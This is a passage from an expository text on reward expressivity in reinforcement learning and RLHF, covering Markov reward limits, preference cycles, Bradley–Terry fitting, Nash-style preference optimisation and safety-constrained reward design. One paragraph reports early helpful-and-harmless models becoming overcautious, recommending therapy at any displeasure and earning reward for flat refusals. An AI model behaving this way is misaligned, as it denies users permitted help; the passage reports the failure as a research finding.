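because each side contains each of the four rewards once, with the same weight. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal with return v, the two unacceptable policies have returns that add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v. Any reward that makes the good policies optimal also makes the bad ones optimal.

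A different discount or different transitions would not help either. We can reach an optimal policy from any other policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering the return at any step. If acceptable policies outrank all others, a path that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, so single changes must connect all acceptable policies within that set. Getting from π₁₂ to π₂₁ takes two changes, and the policy in between is always π₁₁ or π₂₂, neither of which is acceptable.

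The appendix of the same paper turns this example into a trajectory ordering with runs of two steps:

| Run | First step | Second step | Required rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s₀, a₁) | (s₁, a₂) | High |
| 2 | (s₀, a₂) | (s₁, a₁) | High |
| 3 | (s₀, a₁) | (s₁, a₁) | Low |
| 4 | (s₀, a₂) | (s₁, a₂) | Low |

Each of the four state–action pairs occurs in one high-ranked run and one low-ranked run, at the same step. Runs 1 and 2 therefore have the same combined return as runs 3 and 4, so they can't each have a higher return than both runs 3 and 4. This happens because s₁ doesn't record what the robot did in s₀, so taking a₁ in s₁ must get the same reward after either first action. If each first action led to its own copy of s₁, the designer could give a reward of 1 at the end of the two good runs.

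### Finding a reward or ruling one out

For a given environment and task, Abel and colleagues can determine whether a reward exists. Their method uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards,

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where ρ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. The task becomes a set of linear constraints on the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard way to maximize a linear quantity under such constraints, can then solve for them.

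For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first lists the *fringe*, which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then looks for rewards with the largest margin ε such that

$$V^{g}=V^{g'}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{f}+\varepsilon\le V^{g}$$

for all acceptable policies g and g′ and all fringe policies f. (The rewards need an upper limit, since doubling them all would double ε.) If the best ε is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise it reports that none exist.

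Checking the fringe is enough because an improving path from any other unacceptable policy to the optimum must pass through it. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies but each has only 8 neighbours, so two acceptable policies need at most 16 comparisons instead of 79. In the two-state task, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Adding their two constraints gives V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) + 2ε ≤ V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁). The two sums of values are equal, so ε can't be positive and the algorithm correctly reports failure.

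The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, though a full policy ordering can be exponentially long. The method also works only if rewards can take any value. If a designer may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward expresses a policy ordering is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm.

A finding that no Markov reward expresses a task applies only to the chosen description of the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* therefore suggests using the algorithm to detect when that description leaves out something the task needs.

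### Equal or merely better

The algorithm above requires all acceptable policies to have the same return. A looser standard, which Abel and colleagues call the *range* version, lets their returns differ as long as every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one.

Suppose the two-state task rejects only π₂₂. No Markov reward can express this under the equal standard, because if π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ all have return v, the equation above gives π₂₂ the return v as well. Under the range standard, a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ is enough, and the returns are 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0. The paper describes the acceptable policies in this version as near-optimal, but it sets no fixed limit on how far their returns can fall below the maximum, and here one of them has less than half the maximum return. An agent that maximized this reward would always choose π₁₁, so the range version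 doesn't convey that Alice is indifferent among the three acceptable policies.

No Markov reward expresses the original two-state task under the looser standard either. If both good policies had higher returns than both bad ones, the two sums in the equation couldn't be equal.

### One task in two environments

A designer may not know exactly which environment the agent will operate in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

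In their example, a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action a₁ keeps it in the same room and a₂ moves it to the other; in the second, the effects are reversed. The task is to take a₁ in room 1 and a₂ in room 2, so the robot settles in room 1 in the first environment and in room 2 in the second. A reward for being in room 1 therefore works only in the first environment, and a reward for being in room 2 works only in the second.

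The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward of 1 for taking the correct action in each room would solve this example in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state–action pairs, and for policy orderings we can construct one from the two-state robot. Rank π₁₁ first, π₂₂ last and the other two equal in between. Let g₀ and g₁ be the reward for a₁ minus the reward for a₂ in the left and right states. The tie between the middle two policies requires d₀g₀ = d₁g₁. When the robot alternates between states, this means g₀ = 0.9g₁. If it stays in the right state after its first step, d₀ is 1 and d₁ is 9, so g₀ = 9g₁. Both equations hold only if g₀ and g₁ are zero, and then all four policies tie.

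### How often random tasks fail

To find out whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, using 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each set contained two policies. They then varied, one at a time, the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

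In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks were expressible under the range standard than under the equal one. Fewer tasks were expressible as the number of acceptable policies grew, and the drop was most striking as the policies became more different from one another. This fits the two-state example, where the acceptable policies disagree everywhere and the policies that mix them are unacceptable. The researchers caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also a poor sample of what designers want, since the acceptable policies in a real task are usually related by some underlying reason.

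A second experiment used a reward that the algorithm had designed. A simulated robot learned to cross a small grid with a goal and a fire, and on 35 percent of its moves it slipped sideways. Under both acceptable policies, the robot was extremely cautious near the fire. It took the safe action, moving at right angles to the way forward, and relied on slipping to make progress. With the designed reward, the robot quickly learned one of these policies exactly. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. A designed reward is useful for checking the theory, but Alice has to know the acceptable policies before she can compute it.

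### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate looked for whole classes of tasks that no Markov reward can express. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including random ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

Their first theorem concerns tasks that combine several rewards. If a single Markov reward gives the same policy ranking as the combination, the combination must be equivalent to a weighted sum. Suppose three policies have expected scores of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) on two measures, and the designer ranks policies by their lower score. The third policy is best. But a weighted sum gives it the average of the other two totals, so it can't beat both. Strict priorities and minimum thresholds fail for related reasons, except in trivial cases. (A threshold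 is the natural way to state a limit on harm.)

The second theorem covers attitudes to risk. A cautious designer might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference by applying a concave function to the total, so that extra points count for less when the total is already high. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories the same way must have returns related by

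$$G_1=b\,G_2+a,\qquad b>0.$$

A new reward can therefore rescale or shift the return, but it can't bend it into a concave function.

This theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the result can fail when only possible sequences count. In a tree-shaped environment that gives no reward after the last step, a new reward can transform the return in any way. They consider this exception unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer work elsewhere. Their objection is good for a robot in an unfamiliar building but much weaker for text, where each action just appends a known token.

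Their third class consists of *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalizing states with no way back. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, because the states with no way back differ between environments. Much as in the example with two rooms, the limitation arises because the designer doesn't know the environment.

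Agents may still be able to learn tasks that no Markov reward expresses. For many of these tasks, Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that use several rewards or a different objective instead of one Markov reward.

### Rewards with more than one number

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state task with two rewards and a minimum return for each. Action a₁ earns (0, 0) and a₂ earns (1, −1). With γ = 0.9, a policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8, which means its discounted number of a₂ choices must lie between 2 and 8. This number is 0 for π₁₁, 4.74 for π₁₂, 5.26 for π₂₁ and 10 for π₂₂, so only π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, as the task requires.

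Miura also describes geometrically when this is possible, representing each policy's visit counts ρ as a point. One reward with one threshold can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when the *convex hulls* of the two groups, meaning the sets of all weighted averages of their points, don't overlap. They overlap in the two-state task because the two good policies have the same midpoint as the two bad ones. With several rewards and thresholds, the condition is weaker, requiring only that no bad policy lie inside the hull of the good ones. This always holds for deterministic policies unless a good policy has the same visit counts as a bad one, as in the failure with unreached states.

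The solution classifies only the policies on Miura's list. A robot that flips a coin in every state also satisfies both bounds, with an expected count of 5, even though it often takes the same action in both states.

In some cases the problem is that no amount of a lesser good makes up for losing any of a greater one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterizes when preferences need a list of rewards compared in order, with later rewards only breaking ties in earlier ones. It also shows that optimal policies under such lists keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, whereas policies under minimum thresholds can lose them.

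### The axioms behind a Markov reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions for a Markov reward to exist. It starts from preferences about what happens, not about policies. A designer compares probability distributions over finite histories, and one policy is better than another if the designer prefers its histories at every length beyond some point. A Markov reward represents these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

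1. *Completeness:* the designer can compare any two distributions, even if only to call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence:* mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
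5. *Temporal γ-indifference:* putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for every history, and the reward for a step could simply be the change in u. But that reward may depend on the entire past. The fifth axiom removes the dependence. For any step t, it requires

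$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),$$

where t·A means that t happens first and A follows. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step.

The two-state task breaks this axiom. On the right, a₂ is better than a₁ if the robot took a₁ on the left, but worse if it took a₂ there. Since γ(t) can't be negative, an earlier step can shrink a preference between two continuations but never reverse it. The failure with unreached states arises before the axioms apply. Under this definition of a goal, two policies that produce identical histories must be equally good, so a task that distinguishes between them isn't a preference about what happens.

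A designer who chooses a Markov reward therefore accepts all five axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether this is always appropriate. Completeness rules out goals that involve incomparable values, perhaps happiness and justice, and independence rules out some common attitudes to risk.

### Adding history to the state

A Markov reward can express the robot's task if the state records the robot's first direction as well as its position. The reward subtracts a point whenever a move differs from that direction, so a run is optimal exactly when the robot never turns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that later work by Abel and others resolved the two-state example with a similar construction.

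Abel and colleagues study rewards for an environment whose states are already fixed, and they argue that rewards based on full histories may be impractical to learn. On a grid with 16 cells, a robot with four moves has more than a million possible ten-move sequences. But the same-direction task doesn't require the full history. It needs only five memory settings, one for "not moved yet" and one for each direction, which with 16 cells makes at most 80 states.

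Some methods add only the memory a task needs. *Rewarding Behaviors* attaches rewards to formulas about past events and automatically extends the state so that these rewards become Markov. Reward machines are small automata that track progress through a task and output the reward at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards.

With enough memory, a designer can express any ranking of individual runs, since each run can end in its own state with its own reward, as finished responses do in the token-level tree. The designer can also express risk aversion by making the reward at the last step a concave function of the run's total.

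Memory of the current run doesn't help with requirements on a policy as a whole. If the robot has to choose the same direction on every run, wherever it starts, its state would have to record what it does on other runs. Nor can any reward rank policies by the lower of their two average scores. An agent that chooses at random, before each run, between policies that score (4, 0) and (0, 4) can average (2, 2), which this ranking places above both. But under any reward, even one that depends on the run's full history, the agent's expected return is the average of theirs, so it can't rank above both.

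## Ranking complete answers to one prompt

When people compare two answers to the same prompt, they rank individual runs, not policies. Abel and colleagues call this a trajectory ordering, and their alternating robot example shows that some trajectory orderings can't be expressed by any Markov reward. No Markov reward works for the robot because a good run and a bad run can end with the same action in the same state. Two different answers to a prompt can't do this, because the last state contains everything written so far.

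### A reward for every ranking without cycles

For a fixed prompt x and a maximum length, the number of possible responses is finite. The task is a list of statements that one response is better than another, or exactly as good. The list may leave many pairs unranked. Responses that must tie form one group. The ranking has a cycle if a chain of "better than" statements leads from a group back to itself.

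If there is no cycle, we can build a suitable reward. We start from any group and keep moving to a worse one. No group can come up twice, so we eventually reach a group with nothing ranked below it. We give its responses a score of 0 and remove them. We then find another such group among the rest, give its responses a score of 1, and continue, increasing the score by 1 each time, until every response has a score. If y is better than y′, we can't remove y while y′ remains, so y gets the higher score.

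Call this score R(x, y) and pay it at the last token, scaled to offset the discount:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}\gamma^{-(T-1)}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T,\\0&\text{if }t<T,\end{cases}\qquad\text{so}\qquad G=\gamma^{T-1}\,\gamma^{-(T-1)}R(x,y)=R(x,y).$$

The last state and action identify the response, so this is a Markov reward, and its returns satisfy every statement on the list. A cycle, by contrast, would require some response to score higher than itself. A Markov reward can therefore express a ranking of finished responses exactly when the ranking has no cycles. ∎

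The scaling matters because Abel and colleagues treat the discount γ as a fixed part of the environment. Scaling works for any γ above 0, but the rewards can get large. At γ = 0.99, the reward for a 1,000-token response would have to be about 23,000 times its score. With the usual γ of 1, no scaling is necessary.

The robot's task becomes easy in the four-response tree. A reward of 1 for *b* in state (x, a) and for *a* in state (x, b), and 0 otherwise, ranks ab and ba above aa and bb.

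A ranking doesn't determine how far apart the scores should be, and this matters for a model that samples its answers. Suppose three answers are ranked best, middle and worst. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, always giving the middle answer is as good as choosing at random between the best and the worst. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 favour the random choice, while 3, 2 and 0 favour the middle answer. All three sets of scores fit the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the spacing comes from how often people prefer one answer to another.

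### British or American spelling, but not both

Suppose an editor accepts answers in British or American spelling, but not a mixture. The model may choose either but must stick to it, like the robot that must keep moving in one direction. For a single response, a terminal reward of 1 for consistent spelling and 0 for mixed spelling expresses this task. So does a reward that subtracts a point for each word that departs from whichever spelling convention the response used first.

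On the grid, a policy that mixed moves from two acceptable policies could change direction. In the tree, an optimal policy can choose at random between "colour" and "color", because each choice leads to its own later states. After "colour", only British spellings earn the full reward.

The task becomes inexpressible if the reward depends only on the latest token. Consider four versions of a phrase, treating each word as one token:

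| Response | Required rank |
|---|---|
| the colour of the centre | High |
| the color of the center | High |
| the colour of the center | Low |
| the color of the centre | Low |

As with the robot's runs, each of the four spellings occurs in one high-ranked phrase and one low-ranked phrase, and the other words are the same throughout. With γ = 1, the two consistent phrases therefore have the same combined return as the two mixed ones. They can't both score higher than both mixed ones. Letting the reward also depend on the token's position or the token just before it wouldn't help. As with the robot, a small memory is enough, and the reward doesn't need the full text. Here the memory has three possible values ("none yet", "British" and "American").

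A reward still could not express a rule that the spelling must match across all conversations, just as it could not express a rule that the robot must choose the same direction on every run.

### When majority preferences form a cycle

The proof assumes that the ranking has no cycles, which isn't guaranteed when several people vote. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three annotators and three answers. Suppose A is short, B is detailed, and C is built around an example.

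| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Three annotators each rank answers A, B and C consistently, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible. Letting the reward depend on more history doesn't help, because it must still assign each answer a single number.

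If the training data contain every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score, so it predicts a 50 percent preference for each pair, although the real figure is two thirds.

Small changes in the group can change which answer the model writes. Suppose 32 people share the first ranking, 34 the second and 34 the third. B now wins an average of 51 percent of its comparisons, A wins 50 percent and C wins 49 percent. The fitted scores are about 0.027 for B, 0 for A and −0.027 for C. A model that maximized this reward would always write B, even though 66 of the 100 people prefer A to B. If two people switched from the third ranking to the first, the model would always write C instead.

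A KL penalty keeps the optimal policy from always writing B. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal policy writes B about 43 percent of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the InstructGPT value, it writes B about 75 percent of the time and C only 5 percent. So how much the answers vary depends on β, not on how closely people are divided.

### A fitted reward that no annotator holds

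A fitted reward can disagree with the majority even when the majority preferences form no cycle. Consider 100 people with these rankings:

- 50 people rank A first, B second and C third.
- 10 people rank A first, C second and B third.
- 40 people rank B first, C second and A third.

Of 100 people, 60 prefer answer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 90 prefer B to C. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, and a terminal reward could express it. But if all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers B, A, C, which is an order none of the 100 people holds.

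Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proving that with unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their average chance of winning. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*. Here, B wins 65 percent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 percent, because B's large lead over C makes up for its loss to A.

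The percentages also violate the Bradley–Terry formula, which requires the odds of A against C to equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. This gives 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, or a 93 percent preference, whereas the actual preference is 60 percent. Munos and colleagues prove that when no scores can fit every pair, the best fit depends on which pairs are in the data. If the data contained few answers like C, A would score higher than B. A reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore change because the language model produces more or fewer answers of a third kind.

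The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 50 people in the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and their favourite, A, would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe all this as a problem of *hidden context*, information that affects people's judgments but the reward model doesn't receive. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants using its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information lower, though it matters greatly to low-income applicants.

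Suppose the information makes an answer 1 point worse for each of 80 richer students and 10 points better for each of 20 poorer students. On average it helps by 1.2 points. If it made the answer only 2 points better for the poorer students, it would do harm by 0.4 points on average. In both cases, 80 percent of the students would vote against including it. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly, so even an unlimited number of them can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for any deterministic learning method.

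They also identify a condition under which pooling is safe. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others, then under a mild further condition the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Careless mistakes by annotators might add this kind of variation, but a difference in income that makes one particular answer valuable to some people doesn't.

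For a test with real data, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, without labeling which comparisons were which. They checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

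| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that people disagreed about the response for reasons that aren't in the model's data. The cautious version ranks responses by a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises those strongly preferred in some comparisons and strongly rejected in others. This score is still a single number for each response, so it can serve as a terminal reward.

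### Treating preferences as a game

Another approach is to stop looking for scores and optimize the preferences directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this version of RLHF to work by Wang and colleagues in 2023. Two policies each answer the prompt, and the one whose answer a person prefers wins. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

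$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium*. For the 100 people with cyclic preferences above, the solution is to write A 36 percent of the time and B and C 32 percent each. Against this mixture, each of the three answers wins exactly half of its comparisons. The mixture changes only slightly if two people change their rankings.

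Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training doesn't need two separate models. The game is symmetric, so two players that started out identical and learned in the same way would stay identical. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), has one model produce several runs and rewards each run by how often it beats the others. Unlike a fixed Markov reward, the reward for a run therefore depends on the current policy. In the example, A wins 66 percent of the time against a model that always writes B, but only 34 percent against one that always writes C.

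The win rate still applies to a whole run, so the program has to divide it among the steps. Swamy and colleagues give each step an equal share, which keeps the total the same and so leaves the best policies unchanged.

For language models, Munos and colleagues train a *preference model* that reads two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. The first response comes from the current model, and the second comes from a blend of the current and reference models, made by averaging their logits at each token. The reward for the first response is the estimated probability minus one half, along with the usual KL penalty. For a simplified version of the algorithm that stores a separate probability for every response, they prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game. Many earlier methods guaranteed convergence only for an average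 of all past policies, which would require storing many copies of a large model.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network. It identifies a possible source of instability in simple self-play and adds a stabilizing step. The resulting method again has a convergence guarantee for the latest policy.

Game-based training can give a different result from maximizing the average score, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose the model can choose the second answer only if it chooses the first twice as often. A mixture of the two in that ratio has an average score of 0.73, so maximizing the average score favors the mixture over the third answer. But the third answer beats the mixture in 50.5 percent of comparisons,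 so game-based training favors the third answer. Without the restriction, both methods would always choose the second answer. A strong KL penalty can have a similar effect to the restriction.

The game solves the problem of cycles but doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the information out wins 80 percent of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always leaves it out. Random choice is also questionable for some disagreements. It might suit a question of style, but a user who asks for medical advice may not want a randomly chosen answer.

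### How much a single score loses

The case for keeping scalar rewards is that real preferences may be close enough to a single ranking. Swamy and colleagues note that when some reward does explain the preferences, maximizing it is simpler and gives the same solution as the game. A reward model can also score a single response, while a preference model needs at least two.

The SPO experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. When the combined preferences of three groups of voters formed a cycle, SPO found nearly the correct mixture of options, while training with a reward model typically settled on one. When the researchers instead started from an ordinary reward and randomly reversed some of the comparisons, SPO matched reward-model training on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

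In another test, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible overall but only a limited amount in the last quarter of a run. SPO learned this more reliably than the reward model did. That advantage may not hold for text, because the reward model in the experiment was Markov in the robot's physical state, whereas a language reward model takes the whole response as input.

There is less evidence about how often real judgments form cycles. Munos and colleagues describe the consistency of individual preferences as a long-running research question, citing work from 1969 onward. The cycles in their examples and in SPO's tests are artificial, but their experiment on Reddit summaries offers some indirect evidence about a model judge. They compared 14 language models in pairs, using Google's PaLM 2 Large to choose the better summary.

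The published win rates contain a cycle. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the standard RLHF model beat a self-play model 51.1 percent of the time, the self-play model beat a model that averaged earlier versions 51.2 percent of the time, and the averaging model beat the RLHF model 51.0 percent of the time. These margins are small enough that chance could explain them.

The model trained against a blend with a one-eighth weight on the reference model beat all 13 others. It beat the RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time. The researchers warn against treating this as a fair test of the two approaches, because RLHF used a reward model and the other approach used a preference model, and the two may have differed in quality.

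The larger margins also fit the Bradley–Terry formula fairly well. The winning model beat a version trained with a three-quarters weight on the reference model 76.2 percent of the time. That version beat one trained only against the reference model 65.8 percent of the time. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so the winner should beat the third model 86 percent of the time. It actually did so 83.7 percent of the time.

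A single score therefore describes this judge's overall preferences among these models quite well. But the win rates are averages over many prompts, which can hide cycles among the answers to any one prompt. They also come from one judge, released in 2023, so they don't measure how much a group of people would disagree.

### Expressible but not learnable

The proof at the start of this section builds a reward from a ranking the designer already has, but a reward model has to infer the ranking from a limited number of comparisons. Chaudhari and colleagues call the score that supposedly underlies people's feedback the *oracular reward* and point out that it might exist without being learnable.

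Standard RLHF assumes that people's judgments come from a reward score for each prompt and response, that the same text always gets the same score, that the formula linking scores to choices is correct, and that a neural network can approximate the scores. The proof supports only the first assumption, and only for rankings without cycles. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, companies have to train annotators to agree on the criteria so that their feedback fits one reward. Some of the consistency in the data may therefore come from this training rather than from what annotators would otherwise prefer.

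Even with a perfectly consistent annotator, fully ranking just 1,000 responses takes at least about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case, so most possible responses never appear in any comparison. Many reward functions fit the available data perfectly, and Chaudhari and colleagues argue that almost all of them are wrong outside that data.

Other information, like the strength of preferences in the Pell Grant example, is missing no matter how many comparisons people make. Similarly, a reward could rank every answer with genuine citations above every answer with invented ones, but annotators who never look up the citations can't provide the comparisons needed to learn this reward.

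The spelling task shows how an expressible reward can go wrong in training. Suppose every comparison about spelling is between an answer in consistent British spelling and a mixed one, and the annotator always chooses the British answer. A reward for consistency fits these choices perfectly, but so does a reward for the proportion of British spellings. The two rewards differ on an answer written entirely in American spelling, which scores as high as the best answers under the first and below the mixed ones under the second. More comparisons of the same kind would never distinguish the two rewards, but a few that included all-American answers could.

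## Helpful answers with a limit on harm

Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used to study hidden context, contain two kinds of human judgment. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In some chats, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In *red-teaming* chats, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which training treated as the worse one. The core data set contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones.

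Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all red-teaming. A reward model trained on only one kind ranked the other kind much worse than chance, probably because a refusal often wins one comparison and loses the other. Mixing the data mostly solved this, especially for large models. When they made errors on harmlessness count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large reward model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard.

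The language model received the mixed score as a single reward at the end of each response. Early versions became too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal was enough for a good score on red-teaming prompts. Because workers had always picked the more harmful reply, the data also contained little information about what a very good reply to a dangerous request looks like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human comparisons only for helpfulness and trained the harmless assistant starting from the purely helpful one.

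### A separate cost for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separate during training as well. Their annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses separately on each quality. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

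The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a *cost model* C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The safety labels set the zero point of C at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. A limit on harm needs this fixed point, and rankings alone can't provide it because they only determine how responses score relative to each other.

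Dai and colleagues aim to make responses as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every response, so they limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. Under an average limit, very safe answers can make up for a very harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 have an average cost of −0.7.

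To enforce the limit, the program trains the language model on R − λC, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where α sets the step size and J_C is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds its limit. If the model is too harmful, J_C is positive and harm gets more weight in the next update. If the model is within the limit, the weight falls.

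After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's own test prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators found the model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight in GPT-4 evaluations.

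Among later methods, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI combined the criteria within each response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

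$$R(x,y)=h(x,y)\cdot s(x,y).$$

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy and 0 for a severe violation, with values in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative. A response with s = 0 receives no reward, however useful it is, and an empty refusal receives little even though it is safe.

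The researchers tested this against training that rewards correct refusals, using two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. However, an automatic grader rated slightly more of the new model's responses to openly malicious requests unsafe.

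OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with its earlier model o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among the responses graded unsafe, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's and 42.7 percent of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm. This comparison is weaker evidence for the training method because the models differ in many other ways.

The product h·s is a single number for each response, so it can serve as a terminal reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums doesn't rule it out, because the theorem concerns tasks stated in terms of a policy's average scores. The average of h·s depends on which responses are both helpful and safe, not just on the averages of h and s.

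But multiplication doesn't put safety strictly first. A complete answer with h = 1 and s = 0.6 earns 0.6, while a fully safe alternative with h = 0.5 earns 0.5. Whether this trade is reasonable depends on what kind of response gets a safety score of 0.6.

### Harmless first, then helpful

A designer who does want strict priority can have it for individual responses. Suppose each response has a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 and a label, harmful or harmless. The reward

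$$R(x,y)=h(x,y)-2\cdot\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is harmful}]$$

gives every harmless response at least 0 and every harmful one at most −1, and it ranks the responses within each group by helpfulness. This is an ordinary ranking without cycles, so the construction in the previous section covers it.

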